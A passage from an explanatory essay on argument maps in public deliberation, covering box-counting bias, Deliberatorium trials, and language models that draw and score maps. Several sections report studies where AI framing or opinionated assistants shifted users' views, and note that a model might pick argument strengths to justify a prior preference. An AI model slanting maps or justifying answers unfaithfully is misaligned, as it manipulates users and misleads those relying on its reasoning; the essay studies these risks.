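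That isn't foolish, because with nothing to read, people had only the number of boxes to go on, and a side with five arguments may well have a better case than a side with two. In the other three experiments, the boxes contained real arguments. Content mattered a great deal, but the look of the diagram still affected people's judgements, which is more troubling. The number of arguments had the clearest influence, while the results for size were mixed. Readers of the Tilburg drawings had also mentioned quantity far more often than size.

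The number of boxes is a poor guide because it depends on how the mapmaker divides up the reasons. Here is a shortened version of the Mill Street map:

- The council should build a protected bike lane on Mill Street.
  - *Because* a lane would bring trade to the shops.
  - *However*, a narrower road would slow the ambulances.

Another mapmaker, who likes the lane, might draw this one:

- The council should build a protected bike lane on Mill Street.
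  - *Because* more people would stop at the shops.
  - *Because* the shops would sell more.
  - *Because* fewer shops would close.
  - *However*, a narrower road would slow the ambulances.

The map has gone from one box on each side to three for the lane and one against, but nothing about the street has changed. All three boxes depend on the claim that cyclists stop more often than drivers do. Suppose a reader gives that claim a 60% chance of being true. If the three boxes were independent reasons, each with a 60% chance of being right, the chance that all of them were wrong would be about 6%. Because they share a premise, it is 40%, the same as when there was one box. A reader who counts boxes will think the case for the lane is much stronger than it is.

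Careful analysis can also mislead readers who count boxes, but in the opposite way. On the strict map, the objection about ambulances takes up three boxes, one for each co-premise. If each co-premise has an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is only about 51%. Each extra box is another way the objection could fail, but at a glance the boxes look like more support.

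Even a count of separate reasons leaves out how much each one matters. A single delayed ambulance could outweigh several modest benefits to shops. The count also depends on how hard the mapmaker looked for reasons, so the side they know better is likely to get more boxes.

Giving each side the same number of boxes doesn't solve the problem. If there are four good reasons for a proposal and one against it, a mapmaker has to merge or drop some of the four, or pad out the one, to equalize the boxes. It would be better to bracket co-premises, group reasons that share a premise under one heading, and show readers how the groups were formed. Someone still has to decide which claims are the same reason, and opposing sides may disagree about that too.

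## Do groups deliberate better when they argue in a shared map?

A group can also build a map together while it argues. Each member then both edits and reads the map, and the result depends on how well members keep the map organized as well as on how well they reason.

Suppose 300 residents discuss Mill Street in an online forum. Someone raises an objection about ambulances in comment 12, and four others repeat it by comment 90. In comment 61, somebody points out that ambulances could drive down the bike lane, but most of those who repeat the objection never see this reply. A councillor who wants to know whether the objection still stands has to read the whole thread.

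Participedia's *Combined Application of Deliberatorium and Doparie in Italy* (2015), an entry in an online catalogue of public participation projects, traces such problems to software that sorts posts by time. Points on one subject end up far apart, people repeat each other, and users drift towards those who agree with them. The Deliberatorium, developed by Mark Klein of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), sorts posts by subject instead, using the IBIS format of questions, possible answers and arguments. Each post makes one point, and each point should appear only once.

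To raise the issue of ambulances, a resident would find the question "What should the council do about Mill Street?", open the answer "Build a protected bike lane" and add an argument against it. The reply about driving down the lane would go under that objection, as an argument against it. In the moderated version, a post stays pending until a moderator checks it. Moderators move misplaced posts and correct wrong labels. If a post is muddled, they write to its author and explain how to fix it.

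A shared map could leave a better record of the arguments, lead the group to a better decision, change some minds, or make people more willing to take part. It could easily do one of these and not the others. Most of the research is about the record and people's willingness to take part.

### Two hundred students on biofuels

In the first large test, students at the University of Naples spent three weeks mapping a debate about biofuels. MIT Sloan Management Review's *A New Way to Collaborate* reports 220 students, while *Mediating debate through on-line large-scale argumentation* (Iandoli and Zollo, 2010), which apparently describes the same trial, reports 160 members and around 5,000 posts. The researchers knew of no larger online argument map.

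The students covered the subject quickly and thoroughly, and most learned the format. According to an account on Management Innovation eXchange, a website for management ideas, about two-thirds of posts had the right structure at first and about 85% did by the end. The rest usually needed a simple fix, such as relabeling an "idea" as a "pro". Two part-time moderators were enough to support the community.

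That account describes the moderation as light, while Iandoli and Zollo stress that the map needed a lot of it. Both descriptions could be fair. If 15% to 33% of 5,000 posts had the wrong structure, someone had to fix 750 to 1,650 of them.

Students also talked a lot outside the map, possibly because its format got in the way of ordinary conversation. This makes the map a weaker record of the debate, because an objection that two people settle in a private chat still looks unanswered there. No group of students debated biofuels in a forum, so the trial can't show whether the map worked better than a forum would have.

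### A political party tries both formats

Klein and his collaborators compared argument mapping with a web forum in 2012, when supporters of Italy's Democratic Party debated how to reform the country's electoral law. Klein, Spada and Calabretta's *Enabling Deliberations in a Political Party Using Large-Scale Argumentation* describes the study as the first evaluation of large-scale argument mapping to make that comparison systematically.

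The researchers divided 640 people at random into four groups of 160, balanced by demographics. Two groups used a forum and two used a Deliberatorium map for three weeks. Afterwards, the researchers turned the forum discussions into an argument map so they could compare the two. The table uses Participedia's figures for ideas and staff time.

| | Forum | Map |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 290 | 78 |
| Hours of moderation | 3 | 42 |
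| Hours spent mapping the discussion afterwards | 160 | 0 |
| Total hours | 163 | 42 |
| Total hours per idea | 0.56 | 0.54 |

The shared map took about a quarter as much staff time as the other format, mainly because it contained fewer ideas. Each idea took about half an hour of staff time in either format, but each idea in the map had more than twice as many arguments, so the same time produced a more developed discussion.

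The total also leaves out the users' own time. If about half of the 194 people who posted were using the map, an extra hour and a quarter each would cancel out the 121 hours the staff saved. The forum's 160 hours count only if somebody needs a full map at the end, and a council might be happy with a two-page summary.

Whether the map or the forum gives the better record depends on whether the group is short of ideas or of scrutiny. The researchers concluded that a map may not suit a small group that wants to brainstorm, and is more useful with hundreds of people, when ideas come easily but few are examined properly. That seems right, although more arguments per idea need not mean more arguments overall. The forum had 3.7 times as many ideas, so it had more arguments in total unless the map had at least 3.7 times as many per idea.

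The published accounts disagree about how the map affected participation. *Supporting large groups in e-deliberation through online argumentation platforms* (Calabretta, 2014) reports that it did not significantly change how active people were or how many stayed. *Supporting Argumentation in Online Political Debate* (Iandoli, Quinto and colleagues, 2018) reports that the forum produced more activity and that its users thought they had collaborated better. Klein, Spada and Paulson, describing what seems to be the same trial, report similar engagement in both formats and more interactions on the map, though its users found it less intuitive.

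These accounts may rely on different measures of activity. Forum users proposed more ideas, while map users viewed and rated more of each other's posts. Counting only contributions would make the forum look busier, but including ratings might reverse that result. The extra viewing and rating is a good sign for deliberation because it suggests that map users were paying attention to what others had written.

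But the trial had only two groups of each kind. Like studies that compare whole classes, it is closer to a comparison of four discussions than of 640 independent people.

### Calmer posts, but no better feelings

A later experiment tested whether the format affects how people treat each other. In *The medium is the message*, Klein and Majdoubi (2024) argue that forums reward extreme language because new comments soon bury old ones. People exaggerate or insult others to get noticed, and the next person has to go further. On a map, a point stays beside the claim it concerns, however politely it is worded.

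Researchers recruited about 800 people through social media and assigned them at random to a forum or a Deliberatorium map. For two weeks, both groups discussed the same eight newspaper articles, on subjects such as parents who hesitate to vaccinate their children. Nobody moderated either discussion. Google software then rated the posts from 0 to 1 for toxicity, meaning rude or disrespectful language.

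The 915 forum posts had an average toxicity score of 0.19, compared with 0.14 for the 812 map posts, a difference of about 0.35 standard deviations. Posts that scored above 0.3 were twice as common in the forum. The software detects open abuse better than sarcasm, so it may have missed some of the hostility on the map. Toxicity was fairly low in both groups, and Klein and Majdoubi want to repeat the experiment with people and topics that produce more of it.

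The researchers report that chance would produce such a difference less than one time in a billion. That calculation treats every post as independent, but their own theory is that one toxic post provokes another, so the real uncertainty is much greater. The comparison also covers only what people posted. If the angriest participants found the map tiresome and left, its discussions would look calmer even if it had not calmed anyone down.

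Participants' own reports were less encouraging. *The Effects of Argument Visualization Platforms and Empathy Induction on Emotions* (Morrell, Spada and Smith, 2022) describes a randomised field experiment in which more than 1,500 people discussed online news, some using the Deliberatorium and some using Pol.is, which groups people's comments and survey responses. Neither platform significantly reduced negative feelings. Morrell and colleagues think this was probably because people found the platforms unfamiliar and frustrating.

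The two papers may describe parts of the same experiment, since both are about news discussions in the Deliberatorium and Spada worked on both. If so, the map made people's posts more polite but didn't make the experience more pleasant. Politeness still matters to later readers, but frustrated contributors are less likely to come back.

Klein also has a financial interest in the results, as chief scientist and a stockholder of HiveWise, which sells an earlier version of the software. He discloses this, and it doesn't make the results wrong, but he or his collaborators ran nearly all of the Deliberatorium trials. The field therefore needs a test by people with no stake in the outcome, as the Melbourne mapping course did.

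### Do groups make better decisions?

The party trial ended with a vote, but experts disagree about how Italy should elect its parliament, so nobody could say whether the result was right. The vote also can't show who changed their mind. And because everyone supported the same party, the trial can't show whether a map would help political opponents persuade each other. Klein himself told Participedia that the Deliberatorium did not necessarily lead to more decision making.

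A more informative test would use a problem with a best answer that no member could find alone. A researcher might invent three routes for a bike lane and give each of six people different facts about them, so that the best route is clear only once the group has pooled its facts. Groups tend to do badly at such tasks because they keep discussing the facts everyone already has. A map might help, since an empty space under one route could prompt someone with the missing facts to share them. It might also hurt, if people spent their time tidying the map instead of talking.

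Intelligence analysis offers another way to measure quality, because experts can grade teams' reports. CREATE, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, funded software for structured reasoning in teams, including the University of Melbourne's SWARM platform. But SWARM's users drafted, discussed and rated analyses in prose instead of building a shared argument map. Better reports from SWARM teams would therefore be good evidence that structured teamwork helps, but not that shared argument maps do.

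### What students take away from it

Classroom studies come somewhat closer to measuring the quality of thinking, because a teacher can grade what students produce after arguing together, but their results don't favour maps.

In Chad Carr's Questmap study of law students, the mapping class did not score significantly higher on a practice exam. According to van den Braak and colleagues, the mapping students did their five assignments in groups of three or four, while the comparison students worked individually, so even a significantly higher score could have come from working together. The maps also grew no more elaborate over the semester, which is surprising if students were getting better at using them. Van den Braak and colleagues suggest that a format based on IBIS may not suit legal argument. Questmap was mainly meant to help groups make decisions, whereas the exam tested how well each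 student could argue alone.

*Promoting Student Metacognition through the Analysis of Their Own Debates* (Lafuente Martínez and Álvarez Valdivia, 2016) tested whether a map helps a group review a debate it has already had. In Barcelona, 56 trainee language teachers in ten groups debated in a forum for two weeks whether teachers should promote an ideology. Two months later, each group had two hours to find the main ideas, counter-ideas and arguments in a printout of its own debate. Five groups used a mapping tool called DebateGraph, and the other five wrote in Word.

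The instructor's ratings of the analyses did not differ significantly between the text and DebateGraph groups. The text groups found more ideas (6 on average, versus 4), while the DebateGraph groups scored slightly higher for clarity. With five groups on each side, only a very large difference would have been statistically significant.

The students preferred text. They rated their satisfaction with text at 7.8 out of 10, compared with 6.4 for DebateGraph, and text users were much more likely to agree that the exercise had helped them see the weaknesses in their debate. One DebateGraph user complained that the program would not allow certain connections, and the group wished for PowerPoint instead. The DebateGraph groups had also spent the first 45 minutes of the session learning the tool, which left less time for the analysis.

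On a later exam question, students who had used text averaged 7.7 out of 10 and those who had used DebateGraph averaged 6.3, a gap of about half a standard deviation. Lafuente Martínez and Álvarez Valdivia report a p-value of 0.73, but their other statistics imply about 0.07, so 0.73 is probably a misprint. The difference is still not statistically significant, but it is weak evidence that the unfamiliar tool may have lowered scores.

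The earlier classroom research they review is more mixed. Munneke and colleagues (2007) found that students explored an issue more broadly and deeply when they used a diagram to argue. Van Drie and colleagues (2005) found that history students who had not used diagrams or tables reasoned more in later discussions than those who had.

The 0.39 improvement in argumentation from software that supports group work comes from a 2014 meta-analysis by Wecker and Fischer. TUM Clearinghouse's *Does computer-supported collaborative learning promote students’ argumentation skills and knowledge acquisition?* reports that the meta-analysis covered 12 experiments with 1,235 school and university students. Students who used the software argued better, but on average they learned no more about the subject than students without it (an effect size of 0.00).

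Only two of the 12 experiments tested argument maps, and their effect on argumentation, 0.17, was not significant. Five tested "collaboration scripts", which set who should open the argument or give students the beginning of a sentence to complete, and these had an effect of 0.91. Two experiments are too few to show that maps work less well, and the analysis found no reliable difference between the formats. But developers shouldn't cite the 0.39 as a benefit of maps, because most of the evidence behind it comes from other kinds of support. An AI tool could offer a script in an ordinary chat window, without a map.

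### Who files the points?

In every shared map, someone has to decide what each point is and where it belongs. In the Deliberatorium, contributors do this first and moderators correct them. This takes real work, because a resident who wants to write "what about the ambulances?" has to turn the question into a claim, decide which proposal it counts against, and check that nobody has made it already.

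Many people can learn to argue in a shared map. Over 80% of map users in Klein and Majdoubi's unmoderated trial followed the format correctly. *Socratrees* (2018) describes a debate website for ordinary users, most of whom learned to contribute with minimal guidance, although the task remained complex. Volunteers on Kialo add claims to pro-and-con trees, but they chose a website built around that format, so their participation is weak evidence that a town's residents would do the same. The Italian volunteers had also signed up for a research project on a subject they cared about. Even so, only 30% of those who enrolled posted anything, though that is high for an online discussion.

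Moderators may have less to do as users gain experience. Most of the 42 hours of moderation in the party trial came in the first week, before users had got used to the map. If a group debates regularly, this early work could benefit many discussions. A public consultation that brings in new people every time would have to repeat it, and would need moderators who already understood argument mapping, as the graduate students in the Italian trial did.

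Another option is to let people talk normally and have someone else build the map. The European project CATALYST (2015) tested this approach, called "harvesting", with a tool named LiteMap in the online community of the German sustainable-living website Utopia.de. Contributors then have nothing new to learn, but the mapmakers take on the work, possibly on the scale of the 160 hours spent on the Italian party's forum.

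### Should AI do it instead?

Language models can now do much of the filing that has made shared maps so laborious. They can also add points of their own, as a chatbot does in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025).

If AI could map comments well, residents could write as they would in any forum while the model split their comments into single points, merged repeats and placed each point on the map. The map would be ready during the debate, when people could still respond to it, instead of weeks later. It might also represent more people, because those who lack the time or patience to learn the format could still contribute. Klein and Majdoubi say that software that compares the meaning of texts can already automate most of the search for repeats.

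On the other hand, filing a point may help people think. A resident looking for the right place for the ambulance objection has to read some of the case for the lane. They may find that someone has already suggested that ambulances could drive down the lane, and write a better objection or none at all. Klein believes that the Italian map users read through the tree before posting, and that this made the debate clearer. Someone who types a comment into a box and lets AI file it doesn't have to read anything first.

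None of these trials can show how much filing helped, because everyone who argued in a map had to file their own points. Some of the benefits would probably remain if filing were automated. If posts are calmer because each point has a fixed place in the map, it shouldn't matter who put it there. Short posts with one point are easier to rate, whoever split them up. The habit of reading before posting seems more likely to disappear.

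Researchers could test this by randomly assigning groups to a forum, a map where members place their own arguments, or a map where AI places the arguments for them. They could then measure how many of the other side's arguments each member remembers and how well each group solves a problem with a known answer. They would need dozens of groups in each format.

In the meantime, a sensible compromise would be for the AI to suggest a place for each comment and show its author the neighbouring points before posting it. This would take perhaps half a minute. The author would still see the best reply to their objection, and could correct the AI if it had misunderstood them. Participedia warns that even human moderators may let their own views influence where they put a post, and an author who never sees the suggested place cannot object to it.

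## When a language model draws the map, how much of the framing does it decide?

Drawing an argument map involves more than deciding where each comment belongs. Someone also has to set the question, identify the points, merge repeats, word each box, mark it as support or attack, add unstated premises, cut the map to a readable size, weigh the arguments and arrange them on the screen. A language model can do all of this in a minute or two, and most of these choices can favour one side without putting anything false on the map.

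In *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining*, Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues (2026) give a model most of these jobs one at a time, each with its own prompt. They found that models tend to lose track of the overall structure when they map a text in one go. Splitting up the work also makes it easier to see where the map could become slanted.

### From a question to a finished map

Everything else on the map depends on the question. If the question is "Should the council build a protected bike lane on Mill Street?", a lower speed limit has no place on the map. "How should the council prevent accidents on Mill Street?" leaves room for a lower speed limit but makes the shops' trade seem irrelevant.

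How a question is phrased can also affect how one-sided the answer is. *Toward Reasonable Parrots* (Musi, Kokciyan and colleagues, 2025) describes two prompts given to ChatGPT. Asked how to convince the user's parents that the user needed a new smartphone, it gave a list of tactics. Asked whether a child should buy a new iPhone, it discussed the child's maturity and the family's finances. The paper presents this as an illustration and doesn't claim that all models behave this way. To check a map for the same problem, a user can ask for a second map of the opposite claim, that the council should *not* build the lane. The second map should contain the same points with their sides swapped.

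The model also chooses the points on the map. If it is mapping a text, it decides which sentences belong to the argument. If it has only a question, it writes the points from what it learned in training, and Musi and colleagues warn that models repeat ideas that were popular in their training data. Almost any model could suggest that protected lanes prevent accidents, but few would mention that ambulances use Mill Street to reach the hospital. Readers can check extracted points against the text, but when the model has written the points itself, only someone who knows the street will notice that the hospital is missing.

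Merging similar arguments keeps the map short. In *ARGORA*, by Jin, Kim and colleagues (2026), several AI "experts" debate a question, and the software drops a new argument if its text is too similar to others nearby. Software that merges too readily might combine "the lane would slow the ambulances" with "the lane would slow the buses", although delaying a bus matters much less than delaying an ambulance. If it merges too rarely, one objection may fill five boxes. Keeping the original comments under each merged box would let people see what went into it.

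*The GDN-CC Dataset* (Lequeu, Labat and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of rewording more directly, using contributions to the Grand Débat National, a national consultation France held in 2019. Four models rewrote the contributions as clear, self-contained points, which annotators then corrected. The researchers examined 100 of the corrected rewrites. In 72% of the errors, the model had added analysis or a conclusion, even though the prompt told it not to add anything.

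That figure is a share of the errors, not of all rewrites. GPT-4.1 added analysis in 19% of its rewrites, while a much smaller model that the researchers had trained on the annotators' corrections did so in only 2%. The smaller model still misread or oversimplified 12% of contributions. Training can therefore fix much of this problem, but a council using an ordinary chatbot won't get the benefit.

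There is a good case for rewording every comment in the same style. How clearly people write depends partly on their social background, and a uniform style could stop readers from favouring the most polished comments. But some of the detail that rewording removes may matter. A resident who writes that their father waited forty minutes for an ambulance might find this on the map as "emergency response times may be affected".

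The model then has to connect each point to the claim it supports or attacks. Pirozelli and colleagues tested their system on 42 short arguments from a textbook. It found the main conclusion 92.5% of the time. Where the system and the textbook had identified the same points, it connected about 81% of them correctly.

A misplaced link can do more damage than an awkward sentence. Suppose someone answers an objection to a bike lane by saying that ambulances could drive down it. If the model links that reply to the main claim as another reason to build the lane, readers will see an extra point in favour and an unanswered objection. Whoever wrote the reply would probably notice the mistake if the tool showed them where it had been placed.

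A model has more freedom when it supplies unstated premises, because the original text has no wording to compare them with. To complete the ambulance objection, it might add "a narrower road would slow the ambulances". Or it might add "any delay to an ambulance matters more than preventing accidents", which is much easier to reject and makes the objection look weak. Two annotators rated the premises in Pirozelli and colleagues' maps 2.86 out of 3 on average, so models can do this well on simple texts. On contested issues, a better check is to ask the person who made the objection whether they accept the added premise.

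A map of 300 comments will also need pruning. *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) limits its maps to two layers to avoid overloading users, with at most four supporting and four attacking arguments for each argument. Another way to choose what stays is to apply a rule called justified representation, which ensures that opinions with enough supporters don't all disappear. According to *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026), the rule can be too easy to satisfy. If there is room for seven opinions, two very popular ones may be enough to meet it, leaving the choice of the other five unrestricted. A rule based on popularity also can't protect a point that only one person raised, even if that person is the only paramedic in the discussion.

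The last choice is the layout. Readers respond to the number of boxes and may give extra weight to what they see first. A tool could randomize which side comes first, which would cancel out any advantage of coming first across a large group of users, but each user would still see one side before the other.

### What one missing objection does to the score

Some tools also give each argument a strength and combine the strengths into a score for the main claim. *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) does this with a rule called DF-QuAD (short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate"), in which all strengths lie between 0 and 1.

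Suppose the claim that the council should build the lane starts at 0.5. The model gives the accident argument a strength of 0.6, the trade argument 0.5 and the ambulance objection 0.7. The calculation has three steps:

1. Combine the supporters by multiplying together what each one falls short of 1, then subtracting the result from 1. This gives 1 − (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.8.
2. Combine the attackers in the same way. There is only one, so the result is 0.7.
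3. Subtract the smaller total from the larger. Support leads by 0.1, so the claim moves a tenth of the way from 0.5 towards 1, and ends at 0.55. If the attackers had led by 0.1, it would have moved a tenth of the way towards 0.

The table shows how the score responds to some modest changes.

| Change to the map | Support | Attack | Score for the lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
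| Leave out the ambulance objection | 0.80 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Leave out the trade argument | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Include the ambulance objection twice, in different words | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.445 |
| Raise the ambulance objection from 0.70 to 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.475 |

Freedman and colleagues treat a claim as true if its score is above 0.5, so each of the last three changes reverses the verdict. Leaving out the objection doesn't reverse it, but makes a close case look overwhelming.

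The starting value matters even more when the arguments are evenly matched. If the claim starts at 0.8 instead of 0.5, the original three arguments bring it to 0.82. If it starts at 0.2, they bring it to 0.28. A user could mistake either figure for the result of weighing the arguments, when it mostly reflects the starting value the model assigned.

The arithmetic does allow some useful checks. If the claim starts at 0.5, its score and the score of the opposite claim should add up to 1, so a lane that scores 0.55 should have a "no lane" map that scores 0.45. If the model gives 0.7 to both, the way the user asked the question has affected the answer. Jin and colleagues' software also removes one argument at a time and recalculates. In the Mill Street example, removing the accident argument lowers the score by 0.15 and removing the trade argument lowers it by 0.10, while removing the ambulance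 objection raises it by 0.35, so the ambulance objection is the most useful one to check if the user has time for only one. But this method can test only arguments already on the map, so it wouldn't reveal that the model had left out ambulances.

The strengths a model assigns to arguments are hard to check. In one of Freedman and colleagues' examples, a model assessed the claim that Spain once banned Kepler's works. It gave a strength of 0.85 to the argument that the works were once controversial, and 0.70 to an objection that starts by mentioning a lack of precise historical records. A lack of records is a reason to be unsure but hardly evidence against a ban, yet it got almost as much weight. The researchers expected people's ratings to vary widely, so they tested whether the final verdicts were correct instead of comparing the model's strengths with human ratings. That test works for claims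 about Kepler, but not for questions such as whether a town should build a bike lane, which have no known correct answer.

### Glassbox and its forerunners

Freedman and colleagues' method, Argumentative LLMs, has a model write arguments for and against a claim and give each a strength, then uses DF-QuAD to reach a verdict. Its verdicts were about as accurate as those from ordinary prompting. ArgLLM-App turned the method into a website where users can change the strengths with a slider, add arguments, and upload documents for the model to draw on. It handles one yes-or-no claim at a time. It also generates equal numbers of supporting and attacking arguments, so the designers decide how balanced the map looks before the model writes any arguments.

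Glassbox, which Nowak and colleagues released in November 2026, works with open-ended questions. It can draw four kinds of map. One shows supporting and attacking arguments and rates the strength of each, as ArgLLM-App does, and another uses Toulmin's scheme. A third sets out formal logic, with a named rule for each step. The fourth is a Bayesian map, which starts from probabilities and works out what follows from them. Users can let the software choose the format, and it gives a reason for its choice.

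A panel of one to seven AI judges, depending on the setting, checks each map before the user sees it. The judges vote on whether the map is valid, complete and readable, among other things. If most of them reject it, the model that drew it gets their comments and tries again. After one to three failed repairs, also depending on the setting, the user sees the last version anyway, along with the votes.

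In the demonstration about the peer-review request, the model's first draft included two supporting arguments but didn't connect them to the claim, so only the attacks counted. Two of the three judges rejected the draft. Without the judges, the researcher would have seen a map biased against accepting the request because of two missing lines.

Users can edit maps that contain strengths or probabilities, but not the logic or Toulmin maps. They can adjust, add or remove boxes, and the model must then adopt the changes or explain why it won't. They can't edit the main claim, so anyone who objects to the question itself has to start again.

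Nowak and colleagues compared the maps with ordinary step-by-step answers on three sets of test questions, using two models. When the software chose the format, accuracy stayed within two percentage points of the ordinary answers in all six comparisons. Accuracy varied more with individual formats. With Bayesian maps, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 3 points higher on a set of very hard questions, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 4 points lower on the same set. The researchers switched off the judges for these tests, so the results don't show whether the judges help.

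Nowak and colleagues also say that they have not yet checked the judges against human raters. Evidence from a related task suggests that they should. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) compared people's ratings of AI summaries of public opinion with ratings of the same summaries by general-purpose language models. The correlation never exceeded 0.4, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The panel may be good at spotting disconnected boxes but poor at the harder task of judging whether a summary is neutral, so a "pass" from three judges could give users unwarranted confidence that a map is fair.

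### Faithful to what?

Developers often call maps faithful, but they can mean that a map matches a source text, reflects the model's own reasoning, or covers the issue fairly. A map can meet any one of these standards and still fail the others.

The evidence that maps represent their source texts faithfully is strongest for short texts. Two annotators gave the maps of the 42 textbook arguments an average of 2.96 out of 3 for including all the main points and 2.92 for adding nothing unsupported. These texts averaged 332 characters, and a textbook author had chosen them to illustrate how arguments work.

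Pirozelli and colleagues got much worse results with student essays. Their system scored 0.4 out of 100 on a measure that combines how many links a system finds with how many of its links are right. An older system built for such tests scored 56. Much of the failure came from a strict scoring rule, which counted a point only if it began and ended at exactly the same words as the human version. But when the researchers supplied the correct points and asked only for the links, the score rose to just 23. With the same help, their system scored 52 on short medical abstracts. The older system scored 40 on those, but it had to find the points itself. Length seems to make the task harder, and a public debate is much longer than a student essay.

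Mapping meetings is an obvious use for these tools. Bhatia and colleagues describe earlier work by Anastasiou and De Liddo, who used language models to turn meeting transcripts into simple IBIS maps, but give no accuracy figures. The mistakes that AI meeting assistants make in prose are better documented. *Evaluation-as-Search* (2026) sorts 1,049 cases in which an assistant's output went beyond what the transcript supported. In 27%, the assistant confidently paraphrased something ambiguous. In 16% it credited the wrong speaker, and in 13% it made a decision sound more final than it was.

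Because the researchers were searching for failures, these percentages don't measure how often assistants make mistakes, but they do suggest what to look for on a map. For example, an assistant might turn "We could try a lane on Mill Street" into a box labelled "The council supports a lane", which would look as well supported as the boxes around it.

*Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026) proposes five measures of whether a summary preserves a debate's arguments and tries them on debates in the European Parliament. Similar measures could be useful for maps too, because a summary can repeat many of the right words and still lose the connection between a proposal and the reason for it.

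Faithfulness to the model's own reasoning is much harder to establish. Freedman and colleagues call their maps faithful explanations, and they are right in the sense that the map fully explains the score, which DF-QuAD calculates from the boxes alone. But the map doesn't explain why the model wrote those arguments or gave one of them a strength of 0.7. The model might have favoured the lane from the start and chosen strengths to match.

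Nowak and colleagues acknowledge this limit in Glassbox and plan to test whether changes to a map affect the model's answer as they should. For instance, a researcher could delete the ambulance objection and ask for a new recommendation based on the map. If the model still advised against the lane because of emergency access, its answer would depend on something other than the map. Until someone does this test, users should read a Glassbox map as a well-organised justification that they can still evaluate on its merits.

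Fair coverage matters most to a voter, and *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* measured part of it by testing how well 18 models summarised Americans' opinions. For two of the questions, 1,000 people gave their views and said whether they thought most people would disagree with them. The summaries were worse at representing people who thought they were in the minority. The gap was as large as 0.08 on a 0-to-1 scale for the question about tariffs, and about 0.02 for the question about how AI had changed people's lives.

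The gap of 0.08 is slightly larger than the difference in overall score between the best and worst of the 18 models, which was about 0.07. But the minority opinions may also have been harder to summarise. Many expressed uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure, we need more data", which a summary can easily leave out. The researchers therefore also used software to find opinions that were unusual in content. The gaps for these opinions were 0.03 to 0.04, while a random split produced almost no gap. The scores come from an AI judge that the researchers trained on human ratings. It agreed with people better than the general-purpose models did, but its correlation with their ratings was only about 0.48.

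These tests compare a summary with the comments that went into it, so they can't show whether the comments covered the issue. If no paramedic took part in the Mill Street consultation, a summary could represent all 300 residents perfectly and still leave out how long an ambulance takes to get past parked cars. To measure coverage, researchers would need to have experts from both sides agree on the important arguments in advance, then count how many appeared on the model's map.

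### Does AI framing change people's own views?

A tilted map would do little harm if readers ignored the tilt. Experiments with other AI tools suggest that they don't.

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 1,506 people were asked to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. The assistant influenced what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

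*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, from a team led by Sterling Williams-Ceci and Mor Naaman, describes two later experiments with 2,582 people. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the topics included the death penalty and whether felons should vote. People's attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent this. The suggestions also shifted attitudes more than ready-made arguments did.

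People in these experiments were free to reject any suggestion. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of how people write with an opinionated assistant, helps explain why the suggestions still influenced them. The writers accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had chosen which ideas they saw. A map could work the same way. A resident might agree with all five boxes in favour of the lane and never think of the objection that would have changed their mind.

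AI summaries also influence people who only read them. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search results about disputed health topics. Some pages had an AI summary that stressed either benefits or harms. Both kinds shifted readers' attitudes towards the summary by about a quarter of a standard deviation, compared with seeing no summary. Summaries about harms also reduced support for related policies and willingness to act by slightly more than 0.2 standard deviations, while summaries about benefits had no clear effect on either.

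The summary's position had a smaller influence. Moving it from the middle of the page to the top increased the shift in attitudes by 0.10 for benefits and 0.17 for harms, but only the increase for harms was significant by itself. The move did not significantly change policy support or intentions.

*First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, September 2026) found a much stronger effect of order. In the experiment, 278 people rated four Amazon products, including a camera and a dog leash. They rated each product three times, once after reading its description, once after seeing an AI summary of customer reviews, and once after seeing four actual reviews. The researchers randomized whether the summary or the reviews came first, and edited the summaries to be clearly positive or clearly negative.

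People's attitudes moved towards the summary by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when it came before the reviews, but by only about 0.4 when it came after them. The reviews had much the same influence in either position, and could overturn an impression the summary had created. Participants also underestimated the summary's influence. It had the larger effect on about 28% of ratings, but people ranked it as more helpful than the reviews only 16% of the time.

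People probably have firmer opinions about politics than about dog leashes, and the edited summaries were more one-sided than those on Amazon. The effect of order still matters for map tools, because many show people a complete map before they have read or written anything themselves.

None of these experiments used an argument map. A map might reduce the effect by showing that there are objections, or increase it by making the selection look thorough. Research by Govers and colleagues, which Wang and colleagues mention, points towards the second possibility, because AI summaries of social media discussions led people to see polarised threads as balanced.

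### Human editors frame issues too

Newspaper editors, council officers and discussion moderators also choose the question, merge points and leave things out. An AI mapmaker should therefore be compared with a human one, since nobody can draw a perfectly neutral map.

People don't agree on how to divide up an argument either. In the French study, annotators labeled passages as proposals, observations or reasons. Their agreement was 0.54, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They mostly agreed about what people were proposing, but often disagreed about whether a sentence was a reason or an observation.

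*Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) cites an experiment with small groups in which statements written by a model won broader agreement than those written by human mediators. That is impressive if the aim is to find common ground, but it is less relevant to a map, which has to show where people disagree, because a statement can win broad agreement by leaving out the disputed parts.

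AI mapmakers are also much easier to test than human editors, who would not agree to redo the same map over and over. A council can have a model map the same comments twenty times, or map them again with the question reversed or with every comment from one neighbourhood removed, and see what changes.

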